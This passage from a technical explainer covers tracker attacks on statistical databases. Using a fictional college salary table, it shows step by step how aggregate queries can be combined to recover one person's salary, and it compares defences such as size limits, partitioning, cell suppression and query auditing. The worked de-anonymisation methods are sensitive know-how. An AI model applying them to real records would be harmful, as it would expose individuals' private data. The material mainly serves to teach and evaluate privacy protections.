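"M" works for Dodd even at k = 4, where no general tracker exists. The seven men and the eight people in "the men and Dodd" are both within the limits, so the user can pad Dodd with the men as he did at k = 2. The formula fails for some larger groups. If he wants the total for Cook and Knapp, the two women in mathematics, adding them to the men makes nine people, and the system refuses the question.

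Any formula that matches between k + 1 and n − k − 1 records is enough to attack a single individual. Adding one person to either the matching group or its complement then stays within the size limits, so the user can pad his query with whichever excludes his target. A group size in this range exists for every k up to n/2 − 1. In a database of 1,000 people with 520 men, "M" would work against anyone the user could single out until k reached 480.

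Individual trackers have a similar range, since a suitable size for the larger group, A, exists for any k below n/2. The first tracker against Dodd used groups of five and four women. Both are large enough at k = 4, so the user could repeat that attack with the same queries. Denning and colleagues, citing Schlörer, say that individual trackers usually exist even when k is near n/2. A decade later, Adam and Wortmann also reported in *Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases* that trackers can defeat a minimum close to half the database.

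### What remained open above a third

Denning and colleagues did not prove that every refused answer is recoverable when k is above n/3. They did not know whether some combination of three or more formulas could do for these values what the double tracker does for smaller ones, and they did not pursue the question because they doubted that the result would be worth its complexity. In their experience, a user with a particular C in mind could almost always find formulas that worked, but they did not prove this.

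Schlörer's union trackers fill much of the gap. Formulas of the required size can exist for k up to (n − g)/2, where g is again the size of the largest group that no formula can divide. This limit is close to n/2 if the records are varied enough for g to be small. In the college, g is 2, so a union tracker can exist for k up to 5. One consists of "F" and "M AND NOT Adm", which each match five people. If half the records in a database were indistinguishable, g would be n/2 and the method would work only for k up to n/4.

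At k = 6, the college's system answers only questions about exactly six people. No two answered groups can then differ by Dodd alone, and every tracker described so far fails. Even so, a user who can describe enough of her colleagues can calculate her salary. He starts with six people: the other four members of the computer science department and the two men in statistics. They earn $74K. He then asks for six more sums, each time putting Dodd in the place of a different member of the group:

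| Person replaced by Dodd | Total salary of the six ($K) |
|---|---|
| Adams | 69 |
| Grady | 79 |
| Irons | 86 |
| Lord | 86 |
| Engel | 71 |
| Jones | 69 |
| **Sum of the answers** | **460** |

Dodd is in all six of these groups, and each of the six others is in five. The answers therefore add up to six times her salary plus five times the others' combined salaries of $74K. Subtracting $370K from the $460K total leaves $90K, so Dodd's salary is $15K. This method is harder than using a tracker because it takes seven questions and the user must single out six other people as well as Dodd. But raising k any further would shut the system down.

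### What a large minimum costs honest users

In a database of 1,000 records with k = 250, users can ask only about groups of 250 to 750 records. The system refuses about half of all group sizes, yet a general tracker may still exist if some formula matches exactly 500 records. To rule out double trackers as well, the designer would have to raise k to 334, which would allow only groups of 334 to 666.

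Counting the group sizes that the limit rules out understates the loss, because researchers mostly ask about smaller groups. If the records belonged to hospital patients, the limit of 250 would hide the number of people with any disease that affected fewer than a quarter of the patients, along with their average age and average length of stay. Comparisons would also suffer, because at most four non-overlapping categories can have 250 members each, so a breakdown into ten age bands would be mostly blank. With k above a third of the database, no such breakdown could have more than two visible entries.

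In the college database, raising the minimum group size quickly blocks ordinary questions. A user can ask about eight groups by naming a single sex, department or position, such as "women" or "professors", and about six more by combining sex with department, such as "women in statistics".

| k | Group sizes answered | One-trait groups answered, out of 8 | Sex-and-department groups answered, out of 6 | A way to find Dodd's salary |
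|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2–10 | 8 | 5 | Pad with "M" |
| 3 | 3–9 | 6 | 1 | Pad with "M" |
| 4 | 4–8 | 5 | 0 | Pad with "M" |
| 5 | 5–7 | 3 | 0 | Pad with "Math OR Adm" |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | Combine seven groups of six |

By k = 4, a user can no longer ask directly what the women in any department earn, or what the three people in statistics earn together. But the padding that exposed Dodd at k = 2 still exposes her. Because the college is tiny, each increase in k rules out a large share of the possible group sizes. In a database of a million records, a k of 250 would restrict researchers much less, but it would also leave almost the whole range of sizes open to trackers. Protection depends on the ratio of k to n, and to reach n/4 the designer would have to set k at 250,000.

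The limit also withholds information mainly from people who accept a refusal. At k = 4, the database refuses to give the payroll of the statistics department. A researcher with an innocent reason for wanting it could still use a tracker, asking for the payroll of mathematics and statistics together ($143K) and subtracting that of mathematics ($83K) to get $60K.

Denning and colleagues conclude that limits this severe would ruin the database as a source of statistics without securing its records. A modest k is still useful because it stops direct questions about Dodd and forces an attacker to work indirectly. Denning and Schlorer consider the size rule easy to defeat on its own but valuable in combination with other protections.

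### Refusing sizes in the middle

A designer could also keep k small and refuse some of the sizes between the two limits. Michalewicz and Yeo (1988), in *Multiranges and Multitrackers in Statistical Databases*, proposed a size rule based on several ranges and reported that it performed better than the original rule. Michalewicz and Chen (1989), in *Ranges and trackers in statistical databases*, studied what happens when the refused ranges are unevenly distributed.

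Such gaps can block a particular tracker. Suppose the college kept k = 2 but also refused questions about 5, 6 or 7 people. The user could no longer ask about the seven men or the five women. But he could ask about the four female professors, who together earn $87K, and the three of them outside computer science, who together earn $72K. The difference is Dodd's $15K. As long as the system answers questions about groups of two neighboring sizes, two permitted groups may differ by one person.

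The college could refuse questions about groups with an odd number of people, so that no two allowed group sizes differed by one. The user would then ask for the combined salaries of three pairs of people in the computer science department. Dodd and Irons together earn $18K, Dodd and Adams earn $35K, and Adams and Irons earn $23K. Adding the first two totals and subtracting the third gives $30K, which is twice Dodd's salary.

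## Do most databases have a tracker, and how hard is it to find?

A tracker for the college database is easy to find when the whole table is visible, but a user at a terminal sees only answers and refusals. His attack can work only if the database contains a group of a suitable size and he can find a formula for that group without looking at the records. Denning and colleagues examined both requirements in 1979, and Schlörer and Dorothy Denning published more detailed results the following year.

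### When a general tracker must exist

Records that no formula can separate form a class, so a query set always consists of whole classes. The college database has 11 classes, because Cook and Knapp share one and each of the other ten people is in a class alone.

A general tracker must match between 2k and n − 2k records. Whether one exists therefore depends only on whether the sizes of some of the classes add up to a number in that range. Denning and colleagues proved that they always do if

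- n is at least 4k, and
- the records fall into at least 2k + 1 classes.

A single field can provide enough classes. At k = 3, the theorem requires 12 people and seven classes, and the college has exactly 12 people with seven different salaries. A general tracker must then match six people, as the formula "salary from $15K to $20K" does (Adams, Baker, Dodd, Engel, Hayes and Jones). In a hospital database with k = 10, 40 patients of 21 different ages would be enough.

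A similar theorem for double trackers requires the same 2k + 1 classes but only 3k records. At k = 4 that means nine classes and 12 people, so the college was bound to have a double tracker, such as "Math" and "Prof".

### Why 2k + 1 classes are enough

The proof turns the problem into one about whole numbers. If there are more than 2k + 1 classes, treat the surplus ones as a single class. Choose 4k records, with at least one from each class, and suppose that some of the classes contain exactly half of the chosen records. Let T be the formula that selects those classes. In the full database, T matches at least the 2k chosen records in those classes and cannot match the other 2k chosen records, so its count is between 2k and n − 2k. This makes T a general tracker.

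We still have to show that the chosen records always split in half this way. This means showing that any 2k + 1 positive whole numbers that add up to 4k can be divided into two groups with equal totals. Denning and colleagues prove this by induction, but there is a more direct argument.

1. If every number were 2, the total would be 4k + 2. The actual total is 2 less, so there must be some 1s to bring it down. The number of 1s is 2 plus whatever the larger numbers add in excess of 2 each. There are therefore at least as many 1s as the value of the largest number.
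2. Set the 1s aside and place the other numbers one at a time, always on the pile with the lower total. The totals never differ by more than the largest number.
3. There are now enough 1s to make the piles equal. Because the overall total is even, the number of 1s left over is also even, and half of them go on each pile.

For k = 2, five numbers must add up to 8, and there are only three possibilities:

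| Class sizes | One half | Other half |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 |
| 3, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 3 + 1 | 2 + 1 + 1 |
| 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 2 + 2 | 2 + 1 + 1 |

With fewer classes, a tracker may or may not exist. Denning and colleagues give two examples with eight records and k = 2, where a tracker must match exactly four records. If the class sizes are 1, 1, 1 and 5, there is no tracker, because every group has at most three members or at least five. If there are two classes of four, each is a tracker.

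Someone who can inspect all the records can settle such cases exactly. Denning and colleagues describe a method that goes through the classes one by one and lists every group size that the classes so far can produce. For the sizes 1, 1, 1 and 5, the three single records can produce any size from 0 to 3. The class of five adds the sizes 5 to 8, so the required 4 never appears. The method takes time proportional to at most n², which is manageable for a database of moderate size. An administrator could use it to check whether a database has a general tracker, but an ordinary user cannot see the records it requires.

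### The chance that a database has no tracker

Denning and colleagues also wanted to show that almost all databases have a tracker. They imagined *n* records that each fall, independently and with equal probability, into one of *n* possible classes. The theorem guarantees a tracker unless the records occupy 2k classes or fewer. They therefore picked a set of 2k classes, estimated the chance that every record would fall into it, and treated the result as an upper bound on the chance that no tracker exists. In the theorem's worst case, k = n/4, they put this chance below 1% for a database of nine records.

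The calculation is wrong, because it covers only the one set they picked. The records could crowd into any set of 2k classes. Denning and colleagues point out that by symmetry the chance is the same for every such set, but that doesn't make it the chance that the records crowd into some set or other. The difference is large for eight records and k = 2:

| Event | Exact chance |
|---|---|
| All eight records fall into four classes picked in advance | 0.4% |
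| The eight records occupy four classes or fewer, whichever they are | 19.0% |
| No general tracker exists | 1.5% |

The first figure is (1/2)<sup>8</sup>, or 1 in 256 (about 0.4%). The second is much higher because there are 70 ways to pick four classes out of eight. Of the 16,777,216 ways to assign eight records to eight classes, 3,189,376 (about 19%) leave at least four classes empty. Most of these arrangements still have a tracker. For example, when exactly four classes are occupied, the only sizes that rule one out are 1, 1, 1 and 5. The chance of having no tracker is therefore far below 19%, but it is still about four times the supposed upper bound of 0.4%.

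The conclusion nevertheless holds for large databases. When *n* records fall at random into *n* classes, about 63% of the classes receive at least one record, and the theorem applies if slightly more than half of them do, even when k is n/4. For example, with 100 records and k = 25, the records occupy about 63 classes on average, and 51 are enough. The standard deviation is about 3, so a shortfall would be more than four standard deviations below the average. The margin grows in proportion to *n*, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of *n*, so the chance of a shortfall soon becomes negligible. A smaller k requires fewer occupied classes, which makes a shortfall even less likely.

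Another weakness of the 1979 model is that it assumes all classes are equally likely. In 1983, Denning and Schlorer reported on data from 27 databases, whose records were spread much less evenly. They considered tables that sort records by several traits at once. If the traits were independent and their values equally common, a table with an average of 17 records per cell would carry an identification risk of about e<sup>−17</sup>, or less than one in ten million. In the real databases, the risk was about 1%. Some combinations of traits are common and others are very rare, so real records may occupy fewer classes than the model predicts.

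### How much crowding a tracker can survive

Records would have to be extremely crowded to rule out a tracker in a large database. According to Denning, Schlörer (1980), in *Disclosure from Statistical Databases*, showed that a general tracker must exist whenever

g ≤ n − 4k,

where g is, as before, the size of the largest class. To see why, start with an empty group and add the classes one at a time. The group grows from 0 to n records. If its size never falls between 2k and n − 2k, it must jump over the whole range in a single step, and the class responsible for the jump must have more than n − 4k members.

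With 10,000 records and k = 100, the limit on g is 9,600. A database of this size fails the test only if more than 96% of its records are identical in every category field. Suppose sex were the only such field and half the people were men. The database would have two classes instead of the 201 that the 1979 theorem requires, but g would be 5,000, well below 9,600, and "M" would be a tracker.

Schlörer's condition is less useful when k is close to n/4. For the college at k = 3, n − 4k is 0, and no database can meet that limit. The theorem about 2k + 1 classes covers this case, since it requires only seven classes and the college has 11.

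Few databases worth querying would fail both tests at a modest k. Schlörer drew 100 records from a medical database, and nearly all of them were unique on ten traits or fewer, so no single class could have contained most of the patients. Denning and colleagues call it ironic that more varied records make a database both more useful for statistics and more likely to have a tracker.

### How many questions the search takes

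To find an individual tracker, the user has to split the traits he knows into two parts, A and B. If he knows ten traits, there are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 subsets that could serve as A, so Denning and colleagues estimate that he can find a tracker within 1,024 queries, if one exists.

He usually needs far fewer. If he puts one trait into A, then two, then three, the group shrinks from a large part of the database towards the one person who has all ten. He needs a group of between k + 1 and n − k people, and the sequence takes at most nine questions. It misses this range only if one added trait cuts the group from more than n − k people to k or fewer. That can happen if the trait is very rare, but he can then add the traits in another order or use a mask.

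A general tracker doesn't depend on facts about one person, so the user has to search among all possible formulas. Denning and Schlörer (1980), in *A Fast Procedure for Finding a Tracker in a Statistical Database*, showed how to do this efficiently. Let S be the number of distinct possible records, meaning the number of combinations of category values that a record could have. Their procedure finds a tracker in a number of queries of order log<sub>2</sub> S. It works from a small group and a large one, and narrows the gap between them by binary search:

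1. The user starts with a group that is too small to be a tracker, with fewer than 2k members, and with the whole database, which is too large.
2. He forms a group in between by adding to the small group half of the combinations that are in the large group but not in the small one.
3. He asks for its count. If the answer is between 2k and n − 2k, he has found a tracker.
4. If the group is too small, it replaces the small group. If it is too large, it replaces the large group. He then returns to step 2.

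Each round halves the number of combinations that separate the two groups. If Schlörer's condition holds, the search must succeed by the end of the last round. If it failed, a single combination would account for the entire difference between a group of fewer than 2k records and one of more than n − 2k. More than n − 4k records would then have to be identical, which the condition rules out.

If the user ignores salary, the college's two sexes, three departments and three positions give 18 combinations. With k = 2, he needs a group of 4 to 8 people. Suppose he lists the students first, then the female administrators, the male administrators and the professors, starting with the computer science professors.

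| Group | Combinations | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students and female administrators | 9 | 2 | Too small |
| All students and administrators, and the computer science professors | 14 | 6 | Tracker |

He finds a tracker with his second question, even though he listed the combinations in an unlucky order. If he had listed all the male combinations first, the first half of the list would have been "M", which is a tracker. With 18 combinations, the search would take at most five rounds.

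The user can't tell from a refusal whether his group was too small or too large. If he already knows a group of between k and 2k − 1 people that the system will answer questions about, he can find out by asking about that group and the refused group combined. He gets an answer if the refused group was too small, because the combined group is within the limits, and another refusal if it was too large. In the college, he could use the two people from the first row of the table. The extra questions at most double the length of the rest of the search.

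The number of rounds grows much more slowly than the number of combinations. Ten fields with four values each give just over a million combinations, but the search takes at most 20 rounds. Adding ten more such fields raises the number of combinations to about a trillion and the maximum number of rounds to 40. This maximum does not depend on the number of records.

In practice, a tracker may be quick to find. In 1979, Denning and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had made a definitive study of finding trackers in real databases. Denning later reported an experiment on a medical database in which the procedure often found a tracker with just one or two queries. That is only one database, but one would expect this result when k is small compared with n. With n = 10,000 records and k = 100, any trait that between 2% and 98% of the people share is a general tracker.

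### Finding a tracker by guessing

The user may not need a procedure for finding a tracker. Schlörer found that in many real databases, most of the groups that a formula can define are general trackers. Denning and colleagues had already cited an earlier report of his, which found that when all the values of each field are equally common, often more than 99% of the possible nonempty groups are trackers.

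These proportions are high because there are far more ways to form a medium-sized group than a very small or very large one. The 11 classes in the college can form 2,047 nonempty groups. Of these, 1,674 (82%) have between 4 and 8 members, which makes them general trackers at k = 2. In a database of 100 people who all belonged to different classes, about 96% of the possible groups would be general trackers even at k = 20.

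But users tend to try short formulas, which often select small groups, rather than guess at random from all possible groups. Most possible groups have long, unnatural formulas, such as one that joins dozens of unrelated combinations with OR. Of the college's eight groups with a single trait and six groups with a particular sex and department, only five ("M", "F", "CS", "Math" and "Prof") are general trackers at k = 2. That is 36%, compared with 82% of all possible groups.

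Schlörer's counts therefore overstate how often an ordinary guess succeeds, but the user needs to succeed only once. He can also favor broad traits such as sex, which are likely to divide the records fairly evenly. In *Secure Statistical Databases with Random Sample Queries* (1980), Denning judged that trackers are generally easy to find and apply. Adam and Wortmann said much the same in 1989, but they cited Schlörer's paper for it and ran no new experiment.

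### Why the size of a tracker does not give it away

An administrator may not be able to recognize an attack by the size of the groups it asks about. An individual tracker can easily match about a third of the records, which is well away from both limits unless k is very large, so a question about that group looks like an ordinary request for statistics.

The college example shows where the third comes from. Suppose the user can choose any two formulas A and B, provided that Dodd is the only person who fits both. Each of the other ten classes in the college can be in A alone, in B alone or in neither, so there are 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 ways to choose the two groups. The tracker consists of the people in A alone, so on average it contains a third of Dodd's 11 colleagues, or between three and four people. The first tracker used against her matched four.

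General trackers are no easier to recognize. When all the records differ, the most common size for a definable group is about n/2, and a tracker can be as simple as "M", which honest users often ask about. The sign of these attacks is that two of the groups asked about differ by only one person, as the men differ from "the men and Dodd". The system could notice this only by comparing a question with earlier ones, but the size rule is applied to each question separately.

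## Can other refusal rules stop trackers?

The size rule depends only on how many records a query covers. Denning and Schlorer divided the refusal rules known in 1983 into three kinds. Under a memoryless rule, the system decides on each query without a record of earlier ones. The size rule is memoryless, and so is a rule that depends on the query's formula. Under a history-based rule, the system compares each query with those it has already answered. Under a rule fixed in advance, it releases only statistics that the designer has already judged safe.

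Denning and Schlorer compared the rules on security, information loss and cost. Security depends on how many sensitive statistics a user can still work out, and how hard that is. Information loss is the number of harmless statistics that the system refuses. Cost includes setting up the rule and the computation for each query. Denning and Schlorer admit that their measure of information loss is crude because it counts every lost statistic equally, although researchers generally have more use for broad figures, such as the average salary of all women, than for narrow ones.

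### Allowing only AND

Trackers use OR or NOT, so a designer might remove both from the query language. A user could then ask about "F AND CS" but not about "the men and Dodd". Inclusion and exclusion gets around this, because it expresses the missing operators through AND:

q(A AND NOT B) = q(A) − q(A AND B)

q(A OR B) = q(A) + q(B) − q(A AND B)

Flynn, for example, is the only woman in the statistics department. Salaries total $60K for the whole department and $38K for its men, so she earns $22K. With k = 2, the system answers the questions about both totals, and neither formula contains OR or NOT.

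Dodd's salary takes a few more steps to find. The women in computer science earn $18K in total, all the women earn $90K and the female professors earn $87K. Counts show 5 women and 4 female professors, so the one woman who is not a professor earns $3K. Further counts show that both administrators are men and both students are in computer science, so she must be a computer science student. That leaves $18K − $3K = $15K for Dodd.

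Denning and Schlorer explain why the restriction fails in general. Formulas with only AND select the cells of a table, such as the one that sorts people by sex and department. Every larger group is a collection of cells, so a user can add up the cells himself. The restriction adds almost no overhead and honest users lose little, but it gives little protection on its own. It is mainly useful for simplifying other checks. Denning and Schlorer argue that a system with only AND can release more information than one with a freer language, because the freer language forces the designer to set tighter limits.

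### Limiting the number of attributes or the size of the table

Dodd's description uses three attributes: sex, department and position. Refusing any formula with more than two attributes would not stop the calculation above, because it never combines more than two. A limit of one would stop it, since the totals for each sex, department and position are not enough to calculate her salary. That limit would also stop anyone from asking what women in the mathematics department earn.

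The number of attributes is also a poor guide to the risk. Denning and Schlorer compare two tables, each with two attributes, for a database of 500 records. A table whose attributes have 10 and 50 values has 500 cells, many of which may hold a single record, while a table whose attributes have two and three values has only six cells.

A better rule therefore depends on the size of the table. The system calculates the number of cells by multiplying together the number of values each attribute in the formula can take. It refuses the query if the average number of records per cell is too low. The earlier table of 165 records had 20 cells, or about eight records per cell. With a minimum average of 10, the system would refuse every question based on that table, including the one about the single record that combines a2 with b4. If the database had two more attributes, with eight and two values,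 the four attributes could form 16 tables. This rule would permit eight of them, while a limit of one attribute would permit five.

The calculation is quick because the system doesn't have to look at the records. But a table can have a high enough average even if one of its cells contains only one person. The college's table of sex by department has six cells for 12 people, so it passes if the minimum average is 2, although Flynn is alone in her cell. The system could instead use how common each attribute value is to estimate how many records are alone in their cells. This reflects the actual risk more closely but takes more computation.

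Sums are harder to judge than counts. Suppose a table of 20 cells gives totals of a field with 10 possible values. Treating the field as another attribute would make 200 cells, which Denning and Schlorer consider too strict. Ignoring the field is too lenient, because a sum contains more information than a count.

### Checking what an answer implies

The upper limit in the size rule exists because a question about 11 of the college's 12 people implies an answer about the twelfth. In 1980, Friedman and Hoffman proposed extending this check to other groups whose figures a user could calculate from the answer. If someone asks about the men in statistics, the system would check four groups:

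| | In statistics | Outside statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 2 | 5 |
| Women | 1 | 4 |

One group is smaller than k = 2, so the system refuses. This stops an attacker from calculating Flynn's salary from the department's total. The system would also refuse the question about female professors, because it implies an answer about the one woman who is not a professor, so the attacker could not calculate Dodd's salary that way either.

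If a formula joins *m* attribute values with AND, the database must check 2<sup>m</sup> groups. According to Denning and Schlorer, this check usually guarantees security, but not always. At the college, for example, the questions about women in computer science and women in mathematics both pass, since none of the groups they imply has fewer than two people. The answers are $18K and $50K. All the women together earn $90K, so Flynn earns $90K − $18K − $50K = $22K.

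The gap arises because the college has three departments, and the check treats each one only as "in" or "out". To close it, the system would have to check every cell in the table and refuse the whole table if any cell was too small. Denning and Schlorer say this is necessary anyway if the language includes OR and NOT. The rule then withholds as much as a rule about tables and takes more work to apply. At the college, the system would have to hide the pay of women in mathematics because there is only one woman in statistics.

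### Deciding in advance what to release

A designer can avoid judging each question by dividing the records into fixed groups beforehand. In such a partitioned database, a user may ask about any group or combination of groups but never about part of one. The college could use these five:

- the women in computer science (Dodd and Irons);
- the men in computer science (Adams, Grady and Lord);
- the women in mathematics (Cook and Knapp);
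- the men in mathematics (Baker and Hayes);
- everyone in statistics (Engel, Flynn and Jones).

Every answer includes either all of a group or none of it, so however a user adds and subtracts answers, he counts each member of a group the same number of times. This means no tracker can separate one member from another, such as Dodd from Irons. *Data Security* notes that an attack can at best isolate a whole group, and the system answers questions about whole groups anyway. As under the size rule, though, groups of two are too small if members may use the database.

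Partitioning can make ordinary statistics unavailable. To hide Flynn, the college put her in a group with two men. It can no longer give a total for "women" or "men", because either question would split the statistics department. Denning and Schlorer note that partitioning often blocks broad questions like these, although the answers seldom reveal anything about an individual.

Groups also need maintenance as people come and go. If Engel and Jones left, Flynn would be alone, and the college would have to redraw the groups. Dummy records can fill out a group that is too small, or let the system process changes in pairs so that no total changes by a single person. But they distort counts and averages. Denning and Schlorer found partitioning interesting for its high security, but thought it needed more study before anyone could call it practical.

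Census agencies take a more selective approach with printed tables, called cell suppression. They leave out the sensitive cells and then enough others to prevent readers from calculating what is missing. Suppose that the college wants to publish salaries (in $K) by sex and department without revealing Flynn's:

| | CS | Math | Stat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 33 | 33 | 38 | 104 |
| Women | 18 | 50 | 22 | 90 |
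| **Total** | **51** | **83** | **60** | **194** |

Removing only the 22 doesn't hide it, because anyone can recover it from the rest of its row or column. Each row and column with a gap needs at least one more figure removed. The college could remove all four figures for computer science and statistics and keep the totals. Readers could then work out only that the women in these departments earn $40K in total, which puts Flynn's salary anywhere from $0 to $40K.

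The college has had to withhold four of the six cells in this table to hide one. The loss is smaller in a large table, but the agency also has to check every related table, since another one might supply a missing figure. Denning and Schlorer say that this becomes infeasible if users can combine many attributes, and that the pattern of gaps soon goes out of date as the database changes. The method suits publications better than a system that lets people write their own questions.

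An agency working in advance can also use a finer test than group size. For economic data, the US Census Bureau treated a figure as sensitive if a few records made up too large a share of the total. Hayes gave $500 of the $600 that the two men in mathematics contributed to political campaigns. The college might withhold this total under such a test, although the size rule at k = 2 allows it.

### Limiting the overlap between questions

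Fixed groups stop trackers by restricting every user in the same way. A history-based rule can let users choose their own groups and refuse a question only when its answer, combined with an earlier one, could reveal someone's data. In *Secure Databases*, Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979) argued that a statistical database needs such a rule because the decision to answer a query depends partly on what the system has already told the user. An operating system, by contrast, can decide whether a user may read a file without checking what he has read before.

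Researchers have studied a limit on overlap, under which the system refuses a question if its group shares more than *r* records with the group in an earlier question. The two groups in the first attack on Dodd have four women in common, so with *r* = 3 the system would refuse the second question.

Dobkin and colleagues calculated the least number of questions that an attacker then needs. They assumed that every question asks for the sum of exactly *k* records. To isolate one person, the attacker has to cancel out everybody else, so each of the others must appear in at least two of his questions. The first question brings in k − 1 people besides the target. Each further question can repeat at most r of them, so the total is at least

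1 + (k − 1)/r.

The numerator falls by one for each value he already knows, because he needn't cancel it. With groups of 100 and an overlap of at most 10, the formula gives 10.9, which rounds up to 11 questions. Adam and Wortmann judged that for typical values the bound is no practical obstacle.

Dobkin and colleagues also showed that 2k − 1 questions are enough when r = 1, if the database has at least k² − k + 1 records. The college is large enough for their method with k = 3. A user who can describe the people involved asks for five sums:

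| Members | Total salary ($K) |
|---|---|
| Adams, Grady, Lord | 33 |
| Engel, Flynn, Jones | 60 |
| Adams, Engel, Dodd | 53 |
| Grady, Flynn, Dodd | 47 |
| Lord, Jones, Dodd | 38 |

No two groups share more than one person. The last three totals add up to $138K and include Dodd three times and each of the other six people once. The first two totals add up to $93K and include the same six people once each, without Dodd. The difference of $45K is three times her salary.

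Stricter limits can make this impossible. Suppose the college answered only questions about five people and let any two questions share at most one person. The first answer would cover five people, the second would add at least four and the third at least three, which accounts for all 12. A fourth question would need at least two people outside those groups, and none would be left. The database would therefore be secure, but it could answer only three different questions.

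Even a looser limit blocks ordinary statistics, because researchers routinely compare a group with part of it. A single answer about everyone would rule out almost every later question. With r = 1, a user who had asked about the women could not ask about professors, mathematicians or computer scientists, since each of these groups includes at least two women. If the system kept a separate history for each user, two users could evade the limit by dividing the questions between them. Denning and Schlorer concluded that the rule loses too much information to be of practical interest.

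Limiting how many records two groups can share also fails for some kinds of query. *Data Security* describes a database of political contributions in which no two amounts are the same. A user asks for the largest contribution by a journalist and the largest by a woman. Both answers are $5,000, so both must refer to the only female journalist. The user learns how much she gave, even though the two groups share only her record.

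### Keeping track of everything a user can deduce

Overlap is only a rough sign of danger, so the system can instead check whether the new answer, combined with all the earlier ones, would expose someone. *Auditing and Inference Control in Statistical Databases* (Chin and Ozsoyoglu, 1982) presents a method called the audit expert that does this for sums.

The audit treats each answer as a linear equation, just as an attacker does. It keeps a matrix with one column for each person, and each question starts as a row with a 1 for everyone whose value is in the sum and a 0 for everyone else. The system can replace these rows with others, as long as the user's answers can still be written as combinations of them. When a user asks a new question, the system adds its row and simplifies the matrix. If this produces a row with a single 1 and 0s elsewhere, the user could calculate that person's value,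 so the system refuses to answer.

Suppose that the user has received the women's total salary of $90K. He now asks for the second sum in the attack on Dodd, the total for women who are not computer science professors. The men's columns contain only zeros, so the table leaves them out:

| | Cook | Dodd | Flynn | Irons | Knapp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women (answered) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Women who are not computer science professors (new) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
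| First row minus second | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row has a single 1, under Dodd, so the system refuses, regardless of the size of the groups. If the user tried a general tracker and had already received the men's total, the system would refuse his question about the men and Dodd for the same reason. It would also stop the attack at k = 6, which needed seven groups of six people, by refusing only the last question.

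The audit allows far more ordinary questions than a limit on overlap. The college could release the total salary for each sex, department and position, because no combination of those eight sums reveals anyone's salary. But what a user can learn depends on the order of the questions. If he first asked for the total salary of the women who are not computer science professors, the system would answer, but it would then refuse to give him the total for all women.

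The order matters even more when there are several users. If each has a separate matrix, two of them can get one answer each and subtract one from the other. A shared matrix prevents this, but then answering one person's questions can mean refusing questions that others want to ask. Processing a new question takes time proportional to the square of the number of records, so Adam and Wortmann thought the method suitable only for small databases.

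The audit also prevents only the exact disclosure of one person's value. It would allow the question about the women in computer science, and Irons could subtract her own salary to find Dodd's. An administrator can prevent this by entering what Irons already knows into her matrix, but he can't know everything that every user knows. The audit doesn't detect when a user has narrowed Dodd's salary to a small range, either.

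Yes-or-no traits create another gap, because they can take only two values. Shmatikov, in *Query Auditing*, a set of university lecture slides, gives an example with four values that are each 0 or 1. Suppose they record whether four people have a criminal conviction, and a user learns that

x + y + w = 1, y + z = 1, x + z = 1.

The last two equations show that x and y are equal. They can't both be 1, because the first sum would then be at least 2. So x and y are 0, z and w are 1, and the user knows all four people's records. If the values could be any real numbers, the equations would have many solutions. An audit that looks only for a row with a single 1 would therefore let all three answers through.

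### Watching the users

A system can keep a log of users' questions without using it to refuse any. Hoffman and Miller proposed in 1970 that the data bank monitor its users, and Schlörer published a monitoring scheme for databases with online users in 1976. An administrator could look through the log for signs of an attack and question the person responsible. Monitoring leaves honest users free to ask what they like, but it may reveal an attack only after the disclosure, whereas an audit before each answer can prevent the disclosure.

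Denning and Schlorer suggested checking logs for attempts to obtain restricted data, so that the system could use milder restrictions. Repeated questions about very small groups would be an obvious sign of an attempt. But a user who starts with a tracker never needs to ask a forbidden question, so the log may contain no refusals.

Hoffman and Miller warned that a user could hide the questions that extract a record among ordinary ones. The user could ask for the men's total on Monday and the total for the men plus Dodd on Friday, with a hundred routine questions in between. The second formula looks odd, but so do some formulas that honest researchers write. The monitor would have to compare the groups behind the questions to recognize the pair, and that comparison is most of the work of an audit.

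### When a refusal gives away the answer

An audit's refusal can also disclose a value. Suppose a user may ask for the largest value in a group, and the system refuses only if the true answer would expose someone. He asks about three people with the values *a*, *b* and *c*, and learns that max(a, b, c) = 9. He then asks for max(a, b), and the system refuses. He can infer that *c* is 9, because the system would have answered if max(a, b) were also 9.

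If max(a, b) had been 9, the system would have answered, because the user couldn't have told whether a or b was the 9. The user can therefore infer from the refusal that a and b are both below 9, and so c = 9, which is the value the refusal was meant to hide.

Shmatikov gives two more examples, which he credits to the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim. In one, three values add up to 15, and the system refuses to give the largest. The answer could expose someone only if it were 5, so all three values are 5. In the other, all values lie between 0 and 100, and the system must not let anyone learn a value to within 1. A user first asks for the sum of two values, and the system refuses. From the refusal, he can infer that both are close to 0 or both are close to 100. He then learns that the second value and a third add up to 50. The second can't be close to 100, so the first two are close to 0 and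 the third is close to 50.

*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) proposed a remedy in which the system must decide whether to refuse using only information the user already has. It may use the new question, the earlier questions and their answers, but not the true answer to the new question. Users could then work out for themselves whether the system would refuse, so a refusal would reveal nothing new about the values.

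In the first example, the system would consider every answer to max(a, b) that fits what the user already knows. An answer of 9 would be safe, but any smaller answer would expose c. Since an unsafe answer is possible, the system refuses whatever the true answer is, so the user can't tell from the refusal whether it is 9. The drawback is that the system withholds even the safe answer.

This drawback can be severe. In the last example, the sum of two values might be 0, which would reveal both, so a system that followed the remedy strictly would have to refuse every first question of this kind, whatever the values were. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* describes a different approach, in which the system works out everything that each refusal reveals and considers it, along with the earlier answers, when judging the next question.

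The audit expert doesn't reveal salaries in this way, because its refusals depend only on which people each sum includes, not on what they earn. This protection assumes that the user knows who is in each group. In Kenthapadi and colleagues' model, as Shmatikov presents it, the user knows this because his question specifies the records. At the college, he instead writes a formula, and which people fit it may be confidential.

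Suppose the college audits sums of contributions and also accepts salaries in formulas. A user gets the total contributed by the women, then asks for the total contributed by women who don't earn $15K. The system refuses because the difference would reveal Dodd's contribution. It would have answered if none, two or three of the five women had earned $15K, so the user learns something about the women's salaries from a refusal meant to protect a contribution.

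## Does adding noise to the answers stop trackers?

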